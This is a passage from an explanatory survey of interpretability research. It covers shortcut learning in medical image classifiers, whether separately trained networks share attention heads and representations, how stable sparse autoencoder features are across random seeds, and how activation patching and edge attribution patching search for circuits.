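To find the shortcut, the researchers trained an SAE on the X-ray model's activations and kept the 120 features that best separated the two diagnoses. A language model described each feature and rated how likely it was to be a misleading cue. It flagged features for drains, heart-monitor leads and text at the edge of the image. The researchers used these features to identify directions in the activations, then retrained the classifier with a penalty for relying on those directions. Several versions of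 the retrained classifier matched or beat the one trained on balanced data.

This is better evidence than a heatmap, because reducing the model's reliance on the cue improved its performance where the cue was misleading. But the researchers had planted the shortcut themselves. They also worked out the directions from 600 X-rays chosen to include every combination of drain and diagnosis, which a team unaware of the drains could not have assembled. Each test group had only 25 patients, and 56% is barely better than chance.

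Unknown shortcuts are probably harder to deal with. Delzer and Bender (2026) compared ways of correcting image classifiers when data are scarce and the shortcut is strong in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Methods based on explanations of the model generally did better than the alternatives, but most of the methods tested required knowing which images contained the misleading cue. An automated tool that looks for shortcuts by grouping similar heatmaps performed poorly when the cue was complex or when very few images lacked the usual pairing of cue and diagnosis.

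### Finding shortcuts without looking inside

Researchers can also find shortcuts by testing a model on carefully chosen subgroups. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 8,000 patient samples from four types of cancer. Networks appeared to predict genetic and other biological markers from microscope images of tumours. But mutations in the gene BRAF, for example, often occur together with microsatellite instability, so a network can score well by detecting the instability instead of the mutation. When the researchers tested models only on patients who were alike in such a feature, accuracy fell substantially. For some predictions, the networks reached just over 80% accuracy, compared with about 75% for the tumour grade that pathologists already record.

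Another approach is to audit the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each check whether one irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast, separates positive from negative X-rays. The networks detected both shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Sometimes looking at the images is enough. Zech and colleagues had a network that could distinguish X-rays from Mount Sinai's emergency department and its inpatient wards with 100% accuracy. They reviewed the X-rays and found that this was because the two departments used different manufacturers' machines, and one stored its images with inverted colours.

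### The case for simpler models and better reporting

Some researchers think that medicine should mostly avoid models that need this kind of investigation. Ciobanu-Caraus, Aicher and colleagues (2024), in *A critical moment in machine learning in medicine*, recommend first asking "do I really need a complex model here?" Many medical datasets are too small for complex models to be worthwhile, and a logistic regression on variables such as age and blood pressure shows how much each variable counts, so a doctor can notice an implausible weight. They also want reporting guidelines, expert reviewers, and more sharing of data and code. They cite a review of papers from machine-learning conferences between 2017 and 2019, in which only 21% of the healthcare papers shared their code and 23% used data from more than one institution.

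This argument is strong for leakage. The civil war studies gained almost nothing from using complex models. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a form called a model info sheet, on which researchers must explain why their analysis is free of leakage. According to Princeton University's page, the form would have exposed the errors in all four papers. However, outsiders can verify a sheet only if they can rerun the analysis.

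The argument is weaker for medical images, where Ciobanu-Caraus and colleagues accept that complex models can be very useful. Unlike a patient's age, a pixel has no fixed meaning, so a simple formula applied to pixels would not be easy to interpret. DeGrave and colleagues also tried simpler models, including a logistic regression on features extracted by a network, but the gap between old and new hospitals did not shrink. Janizek told Physics World that better data helped much more than a different type of network. He and DeGrave recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative X-rays, so that a model can no longer infer the diagnosis from a hospital's markers and machines.

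## Do separately trained networks learn the same internal parts?

Researchers who find a mechanism in one network, such as the CLIP neurons that respond to both pictures and text, usually hope that other networks contain it too. The universality hypothesis is that they do. The strong form is that the same parts play the same roles in every network trained in a similar way. The weak form is that networks arrive at the same kinds of solution, but each builds its solution from a somewhat arbitrary selection of parts.

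Chris Olah and colleagues made the case for universality in 2020. In the early layers of many image networks, they had found detectors for curves and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, produced by similar circuits each time. If the hypothesis were true in its strongest form, they wrote, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and use it for every new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

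### An early test with clock arithmetic

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguished the strong and weak forms and tested them on small networks they could understand almost completely. One task was a version of addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. A network can compute this by giving each hour an angle of 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. Their sum is a full turn plus 60°, which is the angle for 2. An angle of 150° per hour also works. Then 9 becomes 270°, 5 becomes 30°, and their sum is 300°, which is the angle for 2. Each choice of angle gives a separate circuit, and a network can run several at once and add up their outputs.

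Earlier researchers had found this method in a network trained on 113-hour clock arithmetic. Chughtai and colleagues extended it to other tasks, such as combining two rearrangements of five objects, where matrices take the place of angles. Their networks consistently learned the method, but which circuits formed, how many, and in what order varied with the random seed. One network that combined rearrangements used only two of the six available circuits.

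Chughtai and colleagues took this as good evidence for weak universality and against the strong form. But these tasks may be an unusually hard test of the strong form, because several different circuits can solve them. Text prediction might allow fewer alternatives.

### Matching attention heads across 1,210 training runs

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) looked for the same attention heads in retrained language models. They used 26 architectures. Twenty-four had 2, 4 or 8 layers, with 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLPs, and with one of two optimizers (rules for adjusting the weights). The other two were 12-layer versions of GPT-2 small, one for each optimizer. They trained each smaller architecture 50 times and each 12-layer one 5 times, changing only the seed, for a total of 1,210 runs.

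The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 3 in one run has no special connection to head 3 in another. The researchers therefore compared what the heads attend to. A head's attention pattern on a prompt is a table that lists how much attention each position gives to itself and to each earlier position. If two models read the same prompt, their tables line up. The stability score of a head takes four steps:

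1. Compute the cosine similarity between the head's pattern on a prompt and the pattern of a head in the same layer of another run.
2. Average this similarity over 100 prompts.
3. Do the same for every head in that layer of the other run, and keep the highest average.
4. Repeat this for all the other runs, and average the results.

If a head's best matches in two other runs score 0.9 and 0.5, for example, its stability is 0.7.

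In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, the average stability was 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5. Stability in deeper models generally dipped near the middle layers, and the dip grew with model depth. Letting a head match a head in any layer of the other run raised the scores only slightly.

Attention is never negative, so even unrelated heads score above 0, and a score of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of the heads recur. The score also fell sharply when the researchers lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens. Heads in the early and late layers resembled their neighbours in the same model, while those in the middle were more distinctive. A head in a layer of near-duplicates is more likely to have a good match in another run, so part of the dip may reflect variety within the middle layers rather than differences between runs.

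The researchers also removed heads one at a time and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. In later layers, removing unstable heads tended to hurt prediction more than removing stable ones. If this holds up, the heads most worth explaining would be the hardest to find again in another model. But the correlations were small and noisy, and each was calculated from only the 8 to 16 heads in a single layer.

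All of these models are tiny, with at most 124 million weights, and it is hard to guess what happens in larger ones. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the predictions of the larger models in their study became more alike late in training, but Bali and colleagues found that deeper models had less similar heads. These findings could both be true, since different heads can produce the same predictions.

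### A cheap way to make runs more alike

Layers with larger query weights, which help determine what a head looks for, tended to be less stable. This suggested that keeping weights small might improve stability. Bali and colleagues therefore trained half of their architectures with Adam, a common optimizer, and the other half with AdamW, a version that includes weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step.

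AdamW clearly increased the stability of heads in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLPs. It made little difference to 2- and 4-layer models with MLPs. The models' error on new text hardly changed. The 12-layer AdamW runs also used twice the learning rate, so that comparison isolates the effect of AdamW less well than the others. In the 8-layer models the learning rate was the same, so weight decay is the likely cause of the increase.

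Using AdamW, a small change to the training recipe, made the models' internals more reproducible, so an explanation of one run's heads is more likely to apply to the next run. The experiment did not establish that the models' answers agreed more often. Developers of large language models commonly use AdamW already, so they may have little to gain from this change.

Bali and colleagues also report that the residual stream is much more stable than the heads that feed into it. This is plausible because different sets of heads can add up to the same total. But they measured the residual stream with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how similar the inputs are to one another inside each model. CKA and the best-match score for heads are on different scales, so a higher number for the residual stream is only weak evidence that it is more stable.

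### When and where a part appears

Some aspects of a mechanism may recur even if others do not. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Sean Trott imagines a researcher who finds two attention heads in layer 4 of Pythia-14M that connect adjectives to their nouns. The researcher has no reason to expect the heads with those numbers to do the same job after retraining, and so has to work out what to expect in other models instead.

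In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) borrows an answer from neuroscientists, who compare cells across brains that are never identical. He proposes five axes along which a finding might generalise.

| Axis | What the two models have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | Parts that do the same job |
| Developmental | Parts that form at a similar point in training |
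| Positional | Parts in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | Parts that connect to other parts in similar ways |
| Configurational | Parts that occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations |

Trott thinks two circuits must at least do the same job to count as the same, and that agreement on the other axes adds confidence. He also considers the objection that automated tools may soon find the circuits in each new model, leaving less need to generalise. He replies that researchers would still need some account of what makes two models similar, if only to make sense of all the results.

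Trott applied the axes to one-back heads, which attend mainly to the previous token. He took nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and gave them sentences from ten English stories. At 16 points in training, he measured how strongly each head attended to the previous token.

One-back heads formed at about the same time in every size of model, after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. Their growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. In larger models the heads formed slightly earlier and faster, and ended up with a stronger preference for the preceding token. Their position was less consistent than their timing. In the smallest model, which has six layers, they tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. Across sizes, they tended only loosely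 towards the middle layers.

These correlations probably make the timing look more exact than it is, since any two curves that start low, rise and level off will correlate strongly. There are also few public copies of the models from around the time the heads form, with none between steps 512 and 1,000. Trott measured where the heads attend but not what they contribute to the model's predictions. He deliberately chose an easy case, because almost any language model would benefit from looking at the preceding token.

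In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied a harder skill, working out which meaning of an ambiguous word applies. In two sizes of Pythia, they identified heads whose attention to the clarifying words rose and fell with the model's success during training. They repeated the analysis on every seed of the 14-million-weight model.

### The same method with different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed whole circuits through training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. In one of their four tasks, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store ..." with "Mary". The circuit for this task includes name-mover heads, which copy the correct name, and copy-suppression heads, which make a repeated name less likely.

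Name-mover heads formed after 2 to 8 billion training tokens regardless of model size, just before the skill appeared or at the same time. Later in training, some heads gradually stopped performing their function and others took it over, but the overall method stayed the same. It was also similar across model sizes, although larger models used more parts.

The same type of attention head can help performance in one model and hurt it in another. In the circuit that earlier researchers found in GPT-2 small, copy-suppression heads hurt performance by making the correct name less likely. Tigges and colleagues found that heads of this type helped in Pythia, where they made the wrong name less likely.

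This is good evidence that the same method can appear in models of different sizes. It is weaker evidence that the method would appear across different random seeds, since the comparison used one training run at each size. The tasks were also simple enough for even small models to learn. Models might be more likely to use different methods for a more complicated skill.

### Do whole representations converge?

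Two networks with no heads in common might still organise their inputs in the same way, with "dog" close to "wolf" and far from "teapot". In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that as networks become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared model of reality, even if one network learned from pictures and another from text. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

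Their main evidence came from giving 1,024 Wikipedia pictures to an image model and the pictures' captions to a language model. For each captioned picture, they found the 10 nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many were the same. Image models shared more neighbours with strong language models than with weak ones, but the overlap was still small. For one typical pair of models it was 0.135, or between one and two neighbours out of 10, compared with about 0.01 by chance.

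Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that size alone can make models look alike. With a limited number of inputs, measures such as CKA give higher scores to models with longer lists of activations, even if the models are unrelated. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best pair. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and recorded the scores that came out. They set a threshold t that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescaled the real score:

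calibrated score = (score − t) / (1 − t), or 0 if the score is below t

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. This correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the overlap of neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. Their criticism of CKA may also apply to Bali and colleagues' result on the residual stream, which used 100 prompts and models with at least 512 activations per position.

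Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that image and language models agree in detail even on nearest neighbours. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the same in both models because the set contains only one other car. With millions of pictures, the nearest neighbour in the image model may be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it is a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set to 15 million, the overlap between the models' neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when they enlarged the neighbourhood in proportion, to 1% of the set, which suggests that the models share broad categories but little fine detail. Among the 55 language models they tested, recent ones no longer followed the upward trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

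Koepke and colleagues note that we should expect models trained on overlapping internet data to agree on categories. Shared categories therefore don't have to come from a shared reality, either. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, warns that some apparent alignment may come from spurious correlations.

### Different standards of sameness

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies disagree largely because they apply different standards. Suppose one model places three inputs at 0, 1 and 3 on a line and another places them at 0, 1 and 9. The same pair is closest in both models and the same pair is furthest apart, so every input has the same nearest neighbour, but the distances differ. Matching distances guarantee matching neighbours, but not the reverse. The Platonic hypothesis claims that models match by the strictest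 standard, distance, but its main evidence measures shared neighbours, which is one of the weakest.

Shi and colleagues think both critiques go too far. They say that enlarging the set while still counting 10 neighbours makes the test stricter, which explains at least part of the collapse. Koepke and colleagues say much the same about their own test, so the remaining dispute is mostly about whether broad agreement counts as convergence.

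A more serious objection to Gröger and colleagues is that their correction sets one threshold for the best pair of layers, and this threshold depends on whichever layers score highest by chance. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families they tested. Some families had only three sizes, so this is weak evidence for convergence, but it leaves the question open.

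Shi and colleagues also question *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), which compares models by their minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs. The paper treats links shared between models as a sign of shared global structure, but Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of them only connect an input to its nearest neighbour.

Most of this debate is about comparing image models with language models, but comparisons between models of the same kind matter more for retraining, and they show much stronger agreement. In Koepke and colleagues' largest sets, pairs of language models or pairs of image models still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62. Shi and colleagues compared Pythia models with 410 million weights that differed only in their seeds. Each doubling of the set reduced the overlap by less than 1%, compared with about a third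 when an image model was paired with a language model. So the retrained models seem to agree about as well on close neighbours as on distant ones.

Their distances may still differ, and more data will not necessarily fix this. If one run doubles an activation and halves the weights applied to it, the output stays the same but the distances between inputs change. Both versions fit the training data equally well, but weight decay favours the version with the smallest weights. Shi and colleagues proved this for a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. In their experiments without weight decay, the distances did not match in any of 48 pairs of runs, however much data the runs used. With weight decay and enough data, the distances matched reliably.

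This could help explain why AdamW made attention heads more stable, but the proof doesn't cover attention heads. Tests on image networks gave mixed results. All 96 pairs of networks trained with weight decay on 250,000 images agreed on distances. But all 96 pairs trained without it agreed on neighbours, although Shi and colleagues had predicted that such pairs would not do so reliably.

### The level at which networks agree

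On current evidence, language models trained by the same recipe have similar kinds of parts, form them at similar times and represent similar inputs in similar ways. The layer that contains a given part varies more between models, and the number of a particular head or neuron can't be used to find its counterpart in another run. These findings fit weak universality, though most of the evidence on parts comes from simple mechanisms in small models.

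A claim about one numbered neuron is therefore too specific to explain models in general. "Pythia models develop a head that attends to the preceding token after about 2 billion tokens" is better, because researchers can check it on a model trained with a new seed. But a description can also be so vague that it fits a network with random weights, in which case it explains nothing about what training produced.

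## Does a search for a model's features find the same ones twice?

The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that researchers use to find features can also give different features when retrained on the same model. An apparent difference between two models may therefore come from the SAEs. To measure this effect, researchers keep the model fixed and retrain only the SAE.

### How an SAE works

An SAE has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes the model's activations at one position in the text, a list of numbers h, and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary. Most strengths are zero, meaning that the feature is absent. The decoder holds one direction per feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results to get ĥ, an approximation of h:

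z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here z is the list of strengths, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and σ is the step that sets most strengths to zero. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × penalty(z)

The first term is the squared distance between the activations and the approximation. The second penalises the use of features, and α controls the size of the penalty. An early design, the ReLU SAE, penalises the sum of the strengths. The popular TopK design has no such penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths.

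Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activations are (3, 4). Adding 3 times the first direction to 4 times the second reconstructs the activations perfectly, but so does 5 times the third. Using the third direction alone is sparser, and it is the only perfect reconstruction if just one direction is allowed (k = 1). Real dictionaries are much larger. A typical SAE for GPT-2 represents 768 activations as a combination of 64 features from a dictionary of 16,384.

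The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers have to match the features of two SAEs before comparing them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs features one-to-one to maximize their average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder's weights and once on the decoder's directions, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. That is an angle of about 46°, whereas unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular.

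### Large and small dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. Two SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their features, while two with 32,000 features, trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, shared 42%. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

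Many of the unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE would probably have missed the country-name feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

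Small dictionaries can be much more consistent. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used an SAE with only 15 features to sort the steps in a model's written reasoning into categories. They trained it with five seeds and compared every pair of runs. On average, 14 of the 15 features (93.3%) matched, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.886.

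This dictionary was almost 9,000 times smaller than the one for Llama 3 8B. Venhoff and colleagues also averaged the activations over whole sentences and used only reasoning text, which probably leaves fewer things for features to represent. Paulo and Belrose isolated the effect of size better in their tests on Pythia-160M, where larger dictionaries overlapped less when the other settings stayed the same. Allowing more active features also reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

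### Ninety-six dictionaries for GPT-2

Two SAEs can show whether a feature recurred once, but not how likely it is to recur. To estimate that, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. They took one SAE as a reference and looked for each of its features in the other 95, counting any feature whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7:

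reappearance probability = number of SAEs with a match / 95

A feature with a match in 57 of the other SAEs would score 0.6. The average score was about 0.75. It is not directly comparable with the 30% for Llama 3 8B, because the model and dictionary size differed and the matching rule ignored the encoder.

Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. In their experiments with these settings, 45% to 52% of the features were stable and 8% to 10% were unstable. The unstable share fell at first as they trained on more tokens, up to 10 billion, but then levelled off at about 8%.

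The effect of dictionary size varied. When the researchers increased it from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the share of unstable features fell from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. The researchers had a language model describe each feature from examples of text that activated it. Unstable features often responded to fragments of spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word. Stable ones more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles, such as "no longer" and similar negative expressions. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. In 88 of 100 cases, GPT-5 could tell from the description alone whether a feature was stable.

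To find out which features matter more, Gerasimov and colleagues set some of the strengths to zero and put the resulting approximation into GPT-2 in place of its own activations. Stable features are active about 2.4 times as often as unstable ones on average, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one, which more than makes up for the difference in frequency. Removing the stable features still did much more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's prediction of the next token. The ratio may not make up for differences in strength, since some stable features are much stronger when active.

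### The same space with different axes

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that many unstable features are different descriptions of the same part of the activations, rather than noise that the SAE happened to fit in one run.

Suppose one SAE finds three features that point along the axes of three-dimensional space: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A second SAE finds

(2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3.

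Each of these vectors has length 1, because 2² + 2² + 1² = 3², and any two of them are at right angles. The cosine similarity between a vector and an axis is the vector's entry for that axis, so the highest similarity is 2/3, or about 0.67. No pair reaches the threshold of 0.7, so the two SAEs would have no features in common under a matching test.

But the two sets span the same space, so combinations of either set can produce every point in it. The first axis, for example, is 2/3 of the first vector, minus 1/3 of the second, plus 2/3 of the third. If the model's activations mostly lay along the axes, sparsity would favour the first SAE, which needs one feature where the second needs three. If the activations were spread evenly in all directions, neither set would have an advantage, and the starting weights could determine which one the SAE learned. This is an example of non-identifiability,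 in which the available evidence fits several incompatible explanations equally well.

In GPT-2, the unstable features effectively occupied about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for equally large groups of stable features. The main directions of one run's unstable features also approximated the unstable features in other runs well. On its own, this is fairly weak evidence that unstable features lie in a consistent region across runs, because any two subspaces that large overlap a good deal. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one run worked about as well on other runs, which also suggests a consistent region.

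The researchers then showed that this mechanism can produce unstable features. They made artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. SAEs with different seeds found the other 80 almost every time, but the features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. The SAEs found the same plane but often represented it with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this does not prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

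### Which features recur

In principle, SAEs could find the same dictionary every time. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which two TopK SAEs will learn the same features, apart from their order and scale. The SAEs must reconstruct the activations perfectly with at most k features at a time, the data must be varied enough, and no two different combinations of k features can produce the same reconstruction.

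Real SAEs do not reconstruct activations perfectly, and nobody knows how many features a model has. In experiments with artificial data, agreement between runs depended on the size of the dictionary relative to the number of true features. When the dictionary had twice as many entries as there were true features, the SAEs found the true features well, with an average similarity of 0.95. Agreement between runs was lower, at 0.77, because several entries could represent the same true feature and the choice varied from run to run. When the dictionary had a tenth as many entries as there were true features, agreement fell to 0.60.

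Matched features of TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M had an average similarity of 0.80, which Song and colleagues take as evidence that consistency is achievable. But the average ranged from 0.51 for the rarest group of features to 0.96 for the most common. Barez and colleagues report a similar pattern in their survey, with often fewer than half of the features recurring. They recommend publishing an SAE's stability across seeds alongside its reconstruction error.

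Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer a more optimistic account in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They propose that models build their representations from a fixed set of "atomic" features, and that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. If so, a larger SAE should keep many of a smaller one's features rather than replace them with narrower ones. They tested this on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers for uses such as search. In SAEs with 4,096 features, about 70% of the features had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features.

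This is good evidence that common features are not accidents of one run. It is weaker evidence about the rest of a large dictionary, since 70% of 4,096 is only about 2% of 131,072. The theory allows the less common features to vary.

Training many SAEs to find out which features recur takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which features are stable using six simple statistics from a single run, such as how often a feature is active. Their predictor ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time. The best single statistic was crowding, the average similarity between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded features were more stable than isolated ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

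Features in crowded regions may pass the 0.7 threshold more often because they can match a neighbour of their true counterpart. Lim and colleagues therefore checked whether matched features were active on the same text. The typical correlation was 0.90 for the best match and at most 0.03 for the second best, so most matches seem to be genuine. This supports treating a stable feature as the same feature in each run, but it does not test whether unstable features are different axes for a shared space.

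### More stable dictionaries and their costs

The simplest way to make features more stable is to use a different type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 features. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several values of k, and JumpReLU learns a minimum strength for each feature. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

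| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The older ReLU design is by far the most stable, but it misses about 17% of the variation, while a TopK SAE with a similar number of active features misses 11%.

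Pooling largely avoids this trade-off. Gerasimov and colleagues combined the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. The dictionary explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. On standard tests, its features were slightly easier to explain but slightly less useful for removing or changing specific information in the model.

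The main drawback of pooling is that researchers have to train several SAEs to get one, although as few as four helped. Selecting features by how often they recur also discards rare ones that may be meaningful, like the one for Supreme Court citations. During the brief extra training, some of the selected features drifted towards directions that recur less often, which suggests that such directions are useful for reconstruction.

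Another approach restricts where features can point. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) require every direction in the dictionary to be a weighted average of real activations, with a small deviation allowed. To make this practical, they use K-means to reduce the activations to 32,000 representative points. On the image model DINOv2, the average similarity between matched features rose from 0.542 for an ordinary TopK SAE to 0.927, and the explained variance hardly changed. The published code starts each dictionary from the representative points instead of random directions, so runs that share these points also share a starting dictionary, which may account for some of the agreement. The method may not transfer easily to language models, since Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction with it on text.

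*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) puts the features in a fixed order. It trains the SAE to reconstruct the activations as well as possible from the first feature alone, from the first two, from the first three, and so on, which pushes the most useful features to the front. Matryoshka SAEs do the same for a few large groups of features. On the language model Gemma-2 2B, the ordered SAE's early features were more stable than those of a Matryoshka SAE, but its later ones were less stable, and its average stability over the whole dictionary was lower. It also took more compute to train and reconstructed the activations slightly less well.

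Penalizing large weights makes a larger share of features recur, partly because fewer features survive training. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) found that the penalty raised the share of surviving features that recurred under a strict test from less than 2% to about 35%. But about 90% of the features died during training, leaving 1,699 out of 16,384 in one SAE. The number of shared features therefore rose much less, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller dictionary without the penalty would learn similar features, but they did not test this.

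The training text also affects how many features recur. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on text the model had generated. More features recurred than with collections of instructions and answers, but fewer than with ordinary web text.

### Stable features that the model may not use

A feature can recur in every SAE without affecting the model's behaviour. The SAEs are all trained to reconstruct the same activations, so they may all find a direction along which the activations vary a lot, even if later layers don't use it. Venhoff and colleagues used their 15 stable features only to label reasoning steps, and trained separate directions to make a model take those steps.

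Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable features from GPT-2, so their experiment shows that these features matter as a group, but not that each one matters. To test a single feature, researchers can add its direction to the residual stream while the model writes and check whether the text changes as the feature's description suggests. Jedryszek and Crook did this with 300 features from an ordinary SAE and 185 from the more stable SAE with the weight penalty, leaving out features without a valid description. The text changed as expected in only 6.3% of attempts with the ordinary SAE and 13.0% with the more stable one. They tested only one steering strength, so other settings might work better.

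## Does a search for a model's circuits give one answer?

To explain how a model produces a particular answer, researchers look for the circuit responsible. They found the early circuits by hand, but most researchers now use a search algorithm. These searches usually don't train a second network, so they avoid one source of variation that affects SAEs. They can still return different circuits for the same trained model if researchers change the prompts or settings.

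### From two prompts to a circuit

A connection runs from one part of the model, such as an attention head, to a later part that reads its output from the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections by the usual count. A circuit search tries to find the few that matter for one behaviour.

Suppose the behaviour is subject-verb agreement, and the model has to continue "The keys" with "are" instead of "is". Researchers pair this clean prompt with a corrupted one that calls for the other answer, such as "The key". The search then has five steps:

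1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record how strongly it favours the right answer, for example the score for "are" minus the score for "is".
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record its activations.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but replace what one connection carries with its value from the corrupted run. Measure how much the output changes.
4. Do this for every connection and many pairs of prompts, and average the results for each connection.
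5. Keep the connections with the strongest average effects.

Researchers call the swap in step 3 activation patching. The effect of a connection e on one pair of prompts is

effect(e) = Y(x, m′) − Y(x, m)

where x is the clean prompt, Y is the measure of the output, m is what the connection normally carries and m′ is what it carries in the corrupted run. If patching lowers the preference for "are" from 3 to 1, the effect is −2.

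Computing every effect exactly takes two runs of the model per connection and pair of prompts, or about 6.5 million runs for GPT-2 small with 100 pairs. Most researchers therefore use a faster approximation, such as edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP replaces the separate patched run for each connection with a gradient, the slope of the output with respect to what the connection carries. A computer can calculate the slopes for all connections together:

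effect(e) ≈ (m′ − m) × slope of Y at m

EAP's estimate is exact only if the output changes in a straight line. Suppose Y = m² and patching changes m from 3 to 1. The true effect is 1 − 9 = −8. The slope at 3 is 6, so EAP gives −2 × 6 = −12. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the slope over several steps between the clean and corrupted values. The slopes at 3, 2 and 1 are 6, 4 and 2, which average 4, so EAP-IG gives the correct answer, −2 × 4 = −8.

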